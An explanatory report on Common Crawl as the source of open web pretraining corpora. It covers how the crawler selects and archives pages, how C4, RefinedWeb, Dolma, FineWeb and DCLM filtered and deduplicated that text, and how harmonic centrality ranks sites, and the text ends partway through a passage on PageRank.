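# Common Crawl as the shared source of open web pretraining corpora

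## What Common Crawl is and how its pages become training text

Common Crawl is a small US nonprofit that has collected samples of the public web since 2008 and gives them away. Most of the open text collections for pretraining language models are filtered versions of its archive. Common Crawl did not originally intend the archive for AI developers. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* reports that, for most of the organisation's history, most of its users were researchers from various fields.

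Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to make the actual next token more probable. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. The text needs no human labeling, so almost any text can be used.

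The appetite for text comes from measurements of how the prediction error, or loss, falls as training grows. In the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, which *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) summarises, loss $L$ falls roughly as a power of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L \propto D^{-0.095}$$

Ten times as much text therefore cuts the loss by about a fifth, provided the model is large enough to benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues refined the result in 2022. They found that to make the best use of a given amount of computation, developers should increase model size and token count in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers now often go far beyond that ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. *Agentic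 Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. The company Reflection reports 23.8 trillion tokens in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Wikipedia, the scientific papers on arXiv and the books of Project Gutenberg are each small compared with that figure. Baack observes that most developers consider such sources too small and too uniform to suffice, so web pages still make up a large part of the training data.

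### Founding, purpose and size

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. He had worked there since 2003, when Google bought Applied Semantics, an advertising-software company he had co-founded. In a later interview quoted by Baack, Elbaz said he left because he was concerned that Google's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl was meant to give start-ups and university groups the kind of web crawl that only search companies had. In an early post, Common Crawl argued that falling storage and bandwidth costs had made an open repository feasible. Its stated purpose has since widened. In *Q2 2026 Update*, executive director Skrenta (2026) lists preserving knowledge first, ahead of openness and scientific research.

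For years Common Crawl ran on very little money. *Financing Common Crawl*, a blog post that draws on US tax filings, puts Elbaz's gifts through his foundation at around $4 million. Common Crawl had one employee in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a model that took more than 80% of its training tokens from filtered Common Crawl data. Common Crawl's *About* page lists about 18 staff in 2026 and still names the Elbaz Family Foundation as the primary funder. Amazon Web Services has hosted the archive since 2012 under a sponsorship programme for open data, and anyone can download it for free. Since spring 2026 Common Crawl has also offered an experimental copy of part of the archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

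The archive comes in snapshots, now monthly, each named by year and week. The snapshot CC-MAIN-2026-47 contains pages fetched between 6 and 19 November 2026. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), it holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 TiB of uncompressed content, from 41.2 million hosts and 34.2 million registered domains. A host is one server name, such as news.example.org. A registered domain is the name an owner registers, here example.org, and may have many hosts. The snapshot averages about 53 pages per host. The crawl engineer whom Baack interviewed called the archive's share of all existing URLs "very, very small", and staff reject the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet.

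### From URL to archive: the stages that Common Crawl runs

Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide reproduces archive records for the English Wikipedia article on Saturn, which makes it a convenient page to follow.

The article's URL must first be in CrawlDB, Common Crawl's internal database of known URLs. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by the organisation's crawl engineer, describes three main routes into it. Common Crawl samples links from the pages of the preceding crawl, which supplied about 4 billion URLs in early 2023. It also runs a short exploratory crawl outwards from a list of home pages, the seeds, or starting URLs, which supplied about 1.5 billion. Finally, it samples sitemaps, the lists of URLs that many sites publish for crawlers, which supplied about 4 billion. CrawlDB held 25 billion URLs at the time. The Saturn article has so many incoming links that Common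 Crawl is very likely to find it, but a page that nobody links to and no sitemap lists will normally never become a candidate.

Each Common Crawl snapshot leaves out most known URLs. For each crawl, Common Crawl draws a fetch list from CrawlDB, favoring sites with high harmonic centrality (a score for how closely the rest of the web links to a site) and URLs that are new or not recently visited. A crawl budget also limits the number of pages from each site, so a snapshot includes some Wikipedia articles but never the full site.

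Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to state which pages particular crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and Common Crawl complies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells owners who want to block its crawler, CCBot, to add the lines `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /`. Rules like this are the usual way for owners to opt out of having their content used for AI training, but blocking CCBot also keeps the content from people who use the archive for other purposes. The archive can also miss pages on other sites, because CCBot cannot discover links on pages it may not fetch.

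If the rules permit, CCBot requests the page. CCBot fetched about 3 billion of the roughly 4 billion URLs on a fetch list in Nagel's slides. The causes of failure included error responses, robots.txt refusals, network problems and crashes of the cheap rented machines that do the fetching. The request for Saturn on 30 November 2024 succeeded, and the server's response unpacked to 634,511 bytes of HTML, the markup language of web pages. CCBot does not collect a page's images and style sheets. It also cuts off very long responses. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, and the Saturn article is short enough to be kept whole under either.

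Common Crawl then writes the result to its archive in three formats:

- WARC files hold the raw server response, together with the time of capture, the server's address and other details of the exchange.
- WAT files hold metadata, including the links on each page.
- WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl's software extracts from the HTML.

The WET record for Saturn in the guide is 80,489 bytes long. About seven-eighths of the HTML appears to be something other than text, though the comparison is rough because the WET record comes from an earlier capture, in September 2023. Some of the remaining text isn't about Saturn, because the extraction keeps navigation, headers and footers. The record opens with the page title, followed by the site's menu, with entries such as "Random article" and "Donate". Across the November 2026 snapshot, the WARC files take up 87.78 TiB in compressed form and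 the WET files 6.03 TiB.

Common Crawl's role ends when it publishes the pages it has fetched. It takes measures against spam but otherwise deliberately does little to judge their content. The director told Baack that classifying content is up to the user, because a page of hate speech may be exactly what a researcher on hate speech needs.

### From archive to training text: the stages that a corpus builder runs

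A corpus builder chooses one or more snapshots, then extracts, filters and deduplicates their pages to make a training dataset, called a derived corpus. The order of these steps varies, and some builders repeat a step.

Text extraction usually comes first. The WET files are small and ready to use, but their text includes page menus. Builders can instead extract the text from the WARC files. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), a Common Crawl researcher, reproduced several of the builders' steps on a sample and extracted text from the WARC files with Trafilatura, a program that extracts the main text of a web page.

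The next step is language identification. Common Crawl has automatically labeled the language of its captures since August 2018 (Saturn's text record carries the code for English), and builders can use these labels or run their own classifier. Keeping only selected languages removes a great deal of text. According to Baack, the most popular derived corpora are English only.

Builders filter pages partly with simple rules. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, which would delete "Random article" and "Donate" from the Saturn record but keep the article's sentences. Other rules drop pages that contain words from a blocklist. Many builders also use a quality classifier, a model that scores each page by its predicted usefulness for pretraining, and keep the pages above a threshold. For its corpus Pile-CC, the research group EleutherAI trained a classifier to recognise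 text resembling web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and set the threshold to get a corpus of the size it needed. "Quality" in this literature therefore means a score. Ostendorff cautions that this score is only a proxy for performance on benchmarks, and an even weaker one for a document's intrinsic worth. He says builders discard most crawled pages as low quality.

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical pages or passages. Wikipedia ranks so high in Common Crawl's scoring that its pages are crawled repeatedly, so a corpus builder who combines several snapshots may well have several versions of its article on Saturn that differ by only a few edits. Copies of the article on other websites create more duplicates.

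Finally, the corpus builder or model developer mixes the web text with other material. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from web data. The web text comes from two derived corpora, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and the rest of the mix comes from collections of code, mathematics and scientific papers. From FineWeb-Edu, the developers kept only documents with an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of the total. Both web corpora derive from Common Crawl, and the developers did not deduplicate across them, so a page that passed both sets of filters can appear twice in the mix.

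### What a filter cannot recover

A filter can only select from the pages in the snapshots that a builder uses, so even a perfect classifier cannot recover a page that CCBot never fetched. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by three Common Crawl staff members, makes the same point and concludes that fetch coverage limits the quality of any filter's output.

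Filtering mistakes are also easier to repair than crawling mistakes. When a filter wrongly discards a page, the WARC record normally remains in the archive, so another builder can recover the page years later with a better filter. A page that the crawler skipped may appear in a later snapshot, but only if it is still online, and its content may have changed by then.

The containment follows from logic alone and doesn't show how much useful text lies outside $F$. If the crawler missed only spam and duplicates, the bound would be harmless. The containment also applies to pages, whereas a model trains on text, which is harder to keep out because the same passage may appear on several sites. A newspaper can block CCBot, but its articles can still enter the archive through a partner site that reprints them and allows the crawler.

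Developers can also get text from sources other than Common Crawl. Many add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data, so the Saturn article would reach their models even if CCBot had never requested it. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Smaller developers collect some data too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, of which about 70% comes from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection and most of the remainder from in-house work. But a second source can still depend on Common Crawl, as NVIDIA's web corpus, Nemotron-CC, does because NVIDIA made it by filtering Common Crawl.

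### Kinds of evidence

How much the crawler's choices matter is thus an empirical question, and no single kind of evidence covers the whole process from crawl to training text. Dataset papers describe how the datasets were built and often report the share of text that each step removed, but they start from finished snapshots. Common Crawl's documentation and its staff's accounts explain the rules for the earlier stages, but they go out of date. The *About* page still mentions a cycle of about three billion pages, while the snapshots of September and October 2026 held 2.17 and 2.16 billion.

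Crawl statistics measure coverage, the share of a stated population, such as all URLs in CrawlDB or all registered domains, that CCBot fetched. Coverage of the whole web cannot be measured because nobody knows the web's size. Content audits count the sites, countries and languages in a finished corpus, so their results reflect the combined effects of crawling and filtering. Surveys of robots.txt files show which sites disallow CCBot, but not whether the same text is available elsewhere.

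Simulations can compare crawling policies that Common Crawl has never tried, but only by replaying them on pages that somebody has already fetched. Training experiments come closest to measuring what a model gains or loses, but they are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on models much smaller than Beam. Reported cases, such as a publisher's request for removal, can reveal practices that don't appear in any statistics, but they don't show how common those practices are.

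## How C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM were built from Common Crawl

C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM are widely used English corpora derived from Common Crawl. Their builders published papers describing the processing step by step, so readers can trace what each corpus took from the archive and what its builders took from earlier corpora.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the oldest of the five. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it at Google to pretrain T5, a model that treats every language task as converting one text into another, and described both in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They built a new dataset because earlier ones drawn from Common Crawl were less heavily filtered, were not public, or covered only part of the web, such as news.

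RefinedWeb followed in 2023, built for the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) set out to show that training on web text alone need not produce weaker models. At the time, most developers believed it did, so they mixed web text with books, papers and other hand-picked sources.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, built Dolma (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) as an open counterpart to the undisclosed data mixtures used to train commercial models. Dolma therefore kept to the mixed approach, combining web pages with code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia.

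FineWeb, from Hugging Face, contains only web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose its processing steps by training more than 70 small models to compare the alternatives. DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is a benchmark for methods of selecting training data. In its main track, participants filter a common pool of text, train a model by a fixed recipe and compare scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, also published DCLM-Baseline, the best corpus they could make from the pool. Model developers use this corpus.

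The table shows how the teams built the five corpora. For Dolma, it covers version 1.6 and, except in the last row, only the web part.

| | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma | FineWeb | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 1 (April 2019) | Many, pooled | 25 (2020-05 to 2023-06) | 96 | All before 2023 |
| Raw input | WET | WARC | WET | WARC | WARC |
| Text extractor | Common Crawl's own | Trafilatura | Common Crawl's own | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
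| Language step | langdetect, English at 0.99 or more | fastText, 0.65 or more | fastText, English at 0.5 or more | fastText, English at 0.65 or more | fastText, English |
| Filter | Rules for lines and pages, list of banned words | URL blocklist, Gopher rules, line corrections | Gopher rules, one C4 rule, toxicity classifiers | URL blocklist, Gopher rules, most C4 rules, three new rules | RefinedWeb's rules, then a fastText quality classifier (top 10%) |
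| Deduplication | Exact match of three-sentence spans | MinHash, exact substring, URL | CCNet, then Bloom filter on URLs, documents and paragraphs | MinHash within each snapshot | Bloom filter for near-duplicates |
| Final tokens | About 170 billion | 5 trillion (600 billion public) | 3.06 trillion, of which 2.48 trillion web | 15 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because the teams used different tokenizers. C4's size is the least certain. Raffel and colleagues report about 750 GB of text. Later papers put it at 160, 172 or 175 billion tokens, except for Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, who list about 360 billion. At four to five bytes per token, a usual ratio for English, 750 GB is 150 to 190 billion tokens, which supports the lower figures.

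The five papers also report training experiments, but these compare ways of processing pages CCBot had already fetched, so they cannot show how a different crawl would have changed a model.

### Snapshots and text extraction

C4 comes from a single snapshot, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues identify as 2019-18, so it contains no page that CCBot missed that month. The later corpora pool many snapshots, and a page missing from one can still enter through another. Pooling helps less with pages that the crawler ranks low every month.

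Cost partly determined how many snapshots a team used. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues wanted 2 to 3 trillion tokens and expected cleaning to shrink the raw text at least tenfold, so they downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as they needed to reach that target. For DCLM, Li and colleagues took everything from before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Each document is one capture of a page, so a page that CCBot fetched in ten snapshots counts as ten documents.

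C4 and Dolma both start from the ready-made text in Common Crawl's WET files. RefinedWeb found too many menus and advertisements in that text, so it used Trafilatura to extract the main text from the HTML in the WARC files. It chose Trafilatura based on an earlier comparison of extractors on blog posts and news articles. These make up only a narrow part of the web, but RefinedWeb reports that the result held more broadly.

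The FineWeb team also chose Trafilatura, after models trained on its output did better than models trained on WET text. The DCLM team also found WET text worse, but chose Resiliparse, which performed about as well as Trafilatura and ran eight times as fast, an important difference with 200 billion documents to process. Extractors differ in what they treat as the main text, so two corpora can hold different text from the same capture.

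### Rules for lines and pages

Raffel and colleagues filtered C4 with simple rules. They kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or any word from a public list of obscene words. They also dropped lines that mention JavaScript, because many pages carry a warning to switch it on.

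To remove program code, C4's filters dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, which many programming languages use and ordinary prose does not. LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematics, uses curly brackets too, so the rule can also remove pages with formulas. Common Crawl was then producing roughly 20 TB of text each month, and about 4% of it remained after these rules, language filtering and deduplication.

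The FineWeb team tested the rules on the same April 2019 snapshot, after its own basic filtering and deduplication. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens, a rule on word lengths 4.3% and the curly-bracket rule 2.8%. The rules on JavaScript, placeholder text and policy notices removed less than 0.5% each. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues warn that rules like the obscene-word list can easily block medical and legal pages. Content audits have examined which groups of people lose the most text to the list.

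RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb all use another set of rules, which comes from DeepMind's language model Gopher. DeepMind published the rules but not the model or its training data. The rules discard pages that look unlike normal prose, for example because of their length, share of symbols, lack of common words or heavy repetition.

Before extracting any text, the RefinedWeb team filtered pages by URL. It used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed at adult and fraudulent sites, and scored other URLs by the words in them. It also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv and other sources that developers usually add to their training data separately. After language identification, 48% of the original documents remained. The Gopher rules and a filter for stray lines, such as navigation buttons and like counters, reduced that to 23%, and deduplication reduced it to a little over 10%.

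For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues first ran the pages through CCNet, a pipeline that Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built at Facebook to extract text in many languages from Common Crawl. CCNet identifies each page's language and removes very common paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. It cut the text from 175.1 TB to 27.7 TB. Filtering by language accounted for most of this reduction, removing 61.7% of the text by size.

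The Dolma team then added the Gopher rules and one rule from C4, which removes lines that don't end in punctuation. In their tests, that rule alone had done better than C4's full set. The FineWeb team adopted the other C4 rules but left out the punctuation rule because it removed too much text. Instead, they dropped pages on which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10% of the tokens. Both teams tested the rules by training small models, but the choice of rules also depended on how much text a team was willing to lose.

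Two more of FineWeb's own rules remove pages with many duplicated characters and pages made up mostly of very short lines. The team found the thresholds by comparing two versions of an old snapshot, one of which contained visibly more advertisements and keyword lists. In tests, the three new rules together removed about 22% of the tokens. Across all 96 snapshots, basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, deduplication reduced that to 20 trillion, and the C4 rules and the new rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

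### Quality classifiers and deduplication

The teams disagreed about whether to use quality classifiers. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues used machine learning only for language identification when filtering RefinedWeb, to avoid adding undesirable biases. Soldaini and colleagues reasoned similarly for Dolma. They consider even the term "quality filter" misleading, because they think such filters, including their own, select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

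The Dolma team used classifiers to remove hateful or sexually explicit sentences. A strict threshold gave better benchmark results but removed about a third of the text. They chose a lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3%, so that they could meet their token target. They concluded that future versions should start from more of Common Crawl and filter more strictly.

Li and colleagues made a classifier the central step in DCLM-Baseline. They trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chat models, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative half was a random sample from the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb.

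The team kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores, so a page is likely to be kept if its wording resembles an explanation or an answer to a request. The final 3.8 trillion tokens are about 1.6% of the original pool, though much of that pool was in other languages or was repeated captures.

The FineWeb team used a quality classifier to select FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, but not to build FineWeb itself. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores and kept the documents that this model scored at 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. All 460,000 pages came from one snapshot, CC-MAIN-2024-10, but the team applied the classifier to text from all 96 snapshots.

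Each team also removed duplicates. For C4, Raffel and colleagues looked for exact repetitions of three consecutive sentences and kept one copy. The RefinedWeb and FineWeb teams used MinHash, which finds similar documents by comparing short numerical fingerprints of their word sequences. For RefinedWeb, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues also removed exact repetitions of more than 50 tokens. The Dolma and DCLM teams used Bloom filters, compact tables for checking whether an item has probably occurred before. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include repeated text, because the team deduplicated each snapshot separately and the same page can appear in many snapshots.

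### Borrowing between the corpora

The five corpora share a source, many of their methods and some of their text. Dolma contains C4. Soldaini and colleagues ran C4 through most of their own web pipeline, which removed more of its text, and added the rest to the text from their 25 snapshots. They report 2.28 trillion tokens of web text in one place and 2.48 trillion in another, a difference roughly the size of C4. C4 also gives Dolma text from an April 2019 snapshot, which is older than any of the 25.

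For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues compared C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models) and Dolma, and adopted RefinedWeb's rules because models trained on RefinedWeb scored best. The negative examples used to train their classifier came from a reproduction of RefinedWeb. They deduplicated the data with a modified version of the method that Soldaini and colleagues had developed for Dolma.

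FineWeb reuses part of RefinedWeb's basic filtering, including the 0.65 language threshold, follows RefinedWeb in using MinHash for deduplication, and adds most of C4's rules. RefinedWeb's language classifier comes from CCNet, the pipeline also used to build Dolma. For C4, Raffel and colleagues took three ideas from earlier work on Common Crawl: detecting language automatically, dropping short lines and removing repeated lines.

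Some of the borrowing was between projects that shared researchers. Guilherme Penedo is the first author of both the RefinedWeb and FineWeb papers, and Colin Raffel, the first author of the C4 paper, is a co-author of the FineWeb paper. At least six researchers, including Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, worked on both Dolma and DCLM.

RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline share filtering rules, so a page that fails one of the Gopher rules will probably be missing from all four, and comparing them will not reveal the loss. A developer who combines several of these corpora may therefore gain less variety than their number suggests.

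Marin, an open project to train language models, provides a rough measure of how much text open datasets share. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the project pooled 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of labs. Deduplicating the whole pool removed 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8%, so most of the text was distinct by Marin's test. The figure covers code and other material as well as web pages, and it does not measure how many different pages came from the same sites or passed the same rules.

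### Corpora since 2024

Most newer corpora build on these earlier ones. NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC in December 2024, partly because the latest classifiers were so strict. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a long training run such as the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1. They started from English Common Crawl text, combined several classifiers, relied less on fixed rules and used a language model to rephrase part of the text.

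NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that the dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Rephrasing pages that CCBot fetched produces more text without further crawling, though the model that rephrases them may add information from its own training data.

Hugging Face has continued to expand FineWeb, which had more than 18.5 trillion tokens by 2026, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). In December 2024 the company added FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages and draws on almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots.

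*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a repeat of FineWeb-Edu's construction for the Japanese model LLM-jp-4. The model's developers objected to restrictions that came with Llama-based scoring, so they used the same prompt with an open-source model instead. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Rescored, is part of a training corpus with a target size of about 20 trillion tokens.

The Allen Institute has since made Dolma more like the other corpora. For Dolma 3, which it used to train its Olmo 3 models, it took 104 snapshots, from 2013-20 to 2024-51, which yielded 252.6 billion documents before filtering. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the filtering steps largely follow those of DCLM, and the URL blocklists come from RefinedWeb and FineWeb. The paper names WET files as the input and Resiliparse as the extractor. But Resiliparse works on HTML, which WET files lack, so the input was probably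 WARC files, as for DCLM.

Two other corpora also draw on Common Crawl. TxT360, the largest component of the data for the K2-V2 model, has a web portion built from the WARC files of 99 snapshots. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that this portion contains 6.4 billion documents and more than 3.5 trillion words. *AICC* (2025) presents a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens whose builders used a trained model to extract the main text from HTML, then followed RefinedWeb's practices for filtering and deduplication.

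Atlantic-CC, released in December 2026, replaces both the extractor and the filters of the older recipes with a language model (Liang 2026, *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*). The model receives a page's HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. A large model would be too slow for the whole web archive, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to imitate it and used them to produce Atlantic-CC's 17.1 trillion tokens. The small models make the same keep-or-discard decision as the large one 94.6% of the time.

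Liang tested the method on a fixed pool of Common Crawl data, and the "CC" in the corpus's name suggests that the final dataset also came from Common Crawl. From that pool, the large model produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. DCLM's filter is deliberately strict, so the comparison with Nemotron-CC is a fairer measure of recent progress. Because better processing produced more usable text without any new crawling, filtering may have limited the amount of training text more than crawling did until recently.

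### How many models depend on the archive

Baack examined 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64%, about 30 models, were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. The true share may be higher, because some developers disclose too little about their data to tell. The count includes any model trained on some Common Crawl text, however little.

Common Crawl estimates that its archive supplies 70 to 90% of the tokens in language models' training data. Common Crawl is an interested party, but several documented mixtures fall within that range, including Dolma, which is 81% web text. Others fall outside it. In their overview of datasets, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues put the share of web text at 100% for C4 but only 18% for The Pile, the EleutherAI collection that includes Pile-CC.

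Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80% of the tokens that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, but only about 60% of the tokens used in training, because OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more often.

Baack's count and Common Crawl's estimate are weak evidence about today's leading commercial models. According to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Soldaini and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data. Meta and Mistral published the parameters of Llama 3 and Mixtral but not their pretraining data. Heavy dependence on Common Crawl is therefore well documented for open corpora and the models trained on them, but its extent is mostly unknown for models whose training data is undisclosed.

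### Corpora with other sources

A few open corpora also draw on other collections of web pages. The largest comes from HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual datasets. It combines Common Crawl with crawls by the Internet Archive, the nonprofit behind the Wayback Machine. According to *HPLT 3.0* (2025), version 3.0 started from about 3.3 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020 and 57 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2025, totaling about 7.2 petabytes. The Internet Archive crawls may include pages that Common Crawl missed, but only up to 2020.

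HPLT has also become more dependent on Common Crawl. Version 2.0 used the same Internet Archive crawls but only about a fifth as much raw Common Crawl data, so Common Crawl's share of the raw data has since risen from about a fifth to more than half. The shares in the final text may differ, because filtering doesn't remove the same proportion of data from every source. The project has planned to add another 3 petabytes from ArchiveBot, a separate crawler, which would lower Common Crawl's share.

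Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is more independent. It contains about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or public-domain text, including old books, scientific writing, government documents and code. PleIAs reports a page overlap of under 2% with FineWeb's top 1,000 domains. This is strong evidence against large-scale copying from those domains, but it doesn't show how much the two corpora share elsewhere.

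*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) uses Common Corpus for a training set of books, science and structured knowledge, but excludes its Open Web part, noting that it may contain Common Crawl data.

National web archives are another possible source. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus of 24.6 million documents and 41 billion tokens, drawn from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Atlantic-CC is more than 400 times as large as this corpus. News sites and blogs dominate the Portuguese corpus, which the paper attributes to the strong presence of professional publishers in the archive. The paper also tests a method developed on Common Crawl, Nemotron-CC's practice of exempting pages with high classifier scores from the fixed rules.

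## How the crawler chooses pages, from its documentation and staff

Common Crawl's crawl engineer, Nagel, has given the most detailed accounts of how the crawler chooses pages, in his lecture slides of February 2023 and in answers over several years on Common Crawl's public mailing list. No single document sets out the whole process.

To study the process from outside, Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. He also read Common Crawl's website and Elbaz's published interviews. On Common Crawl's mailing list, he examined 376 threads from January 2020 to October 2023 and searched older ones by keyword.

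Baack interviewed Nagel and drew on his slides and posts, so the agreement between these sources is weak confirmation. They also describe design and intent, and cannot show which pages the rules select in practice. Outsiders can check part of the process because the code that picks URLs for fetching is public, but CrawlDB is not public. Nagel told Stegrell (2023, *Mixture of questions*) that it includes URLs CCBot never tried to fetch, so outsiders cannot see the full list of candidates that Common Crawl passed over.

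### Three periods of selection

From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl ran a crawler that Ahad Rana developed in-house. It prioritized pages using PageRank, the link-based score that Google's founders devised for their search engine. Each crawl took months. Common Crawl produced three datasets in this period, with 8.5 billion captures of 6.7 billion different URLs.

In 2013 Common Crawl switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, and began to rely on URL lists from blekko, a search-engine start-up that used human editors to fight spam. Blekko had offered its ranking data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl (2012) said in *blekko donates search data to Common Crawl* that the data would improve the quality of the crawl and reduce spam, pornography and excessive search-engine optimisation. Blekko's ranking largely determined which pages entered the archive for several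 years.

During this period CCBot did not follow links. Common Crawl turned the donated list into a CrawlDB, drew fetch lists from it and fetched those pages, so a snapshot could omit pages linked from the ones it contained. For example, a user reported in *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (Portabella, 2016) that a snapshot contained the home page of ipc.com but not the company's "Mission and Values" page, one click away. Nagel replied that the URL was probably missing from CrawlDB, which then held about 7 billion URLs, mostly from blekko and the search-marketing company Moz.

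Blekko's donations of URLs ended in 2015, and later donations, of up to 400 million URLs, were too small to keep CCBot supplied. It kept returning to the same pages. Of the 1.95 billion different URLs it fetched in July and August 2016, it fetched about 1.25 billion in both months.

Since 2017, Common Crawl has ranked sites by harmonic centrality. It builds a graph of the links found in three monthly crawls, calculates the scores and uses them to guide the next three crawls. The change was gradual, as some seed donations continued until 2018. Ostendorff and Paris et al. both say that harmonic centrality was still guiding the crawl in 2026.

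A corpus that includes old snapshots reflects the rules the crawler followed when those snapshots were made. Harmonic centrality guided the selection of all the Common Crawl pages in C4 and Dolma 1.6, whose snapshots date from 2019 or later. But the oldest pages in Dolma 3 and HPLT 3.0 come from the years when the crawler used donated lists, and later changes to the crawler cannot add the pages those lists left out of the old snapshots.

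### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality measures how easily one can reach a site by following links from all the other sites. Let $d(u,v)$ be the smallest number of links on a path from site $u$ to site $v$. The harmonic centrality of $v$ is

$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

where the sum runs over all other sites $u$. A site that links directly to $v$ adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to $v$ adds nothing.

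In an example with six sites (A, B, C, D, H and S), A, B and C each link to H, and D links to A and S. H gets 1 point each from A, B and C, and 1/2 from D, which reaches it through A, for a total of 3.5. Only D has a path to S, so S scores 1.

If H added a link to S, the score of S would also rise to 3.5, because D and H would be one link away and A, B and C would be two links away. A single link from a well-connected site can therefore raise a site's score more than several links from obscure ones.

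*Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) proposed harmonic centrality as a correction to closeness, an older measure equal to 1 divided by the sum of all the distances to $v$. If even one site has no path to $v$, that sum is infinite and the closeness of $v$ is zero. On the web, many sites have no path to one another. Harmonic centrality avoids this problem because a site with no path to $v$ adds zero to the total.

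Boldi and Vigna also set three conditions for a sensible measure. A site's score should rise with the size of the group it belongs to, with the density of links around it, and whenever it receives a new link. Of the measures they compared, only harmonic centrality met all three. These conditions concern the structure of links, not the usefulness of a site's text.

Common Crawl's web-graph statistics page gives the distance in the reverse order, as $d(v,u)$. Taken literally, this formula would let a site raise its own score by linking to others. The reversal is probably just a difference in notation, since the page refers readers to Boldi and Vigna's paper for details and Baack describes the score as depending on links from other domains.

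### PageRank and resistance to spam

PageRank also uses links, but a site divides its score among the sites it links to. A common form is

$$PR(v)=\frac{1-\alpha}{N}+\alpha\sum_{u\to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

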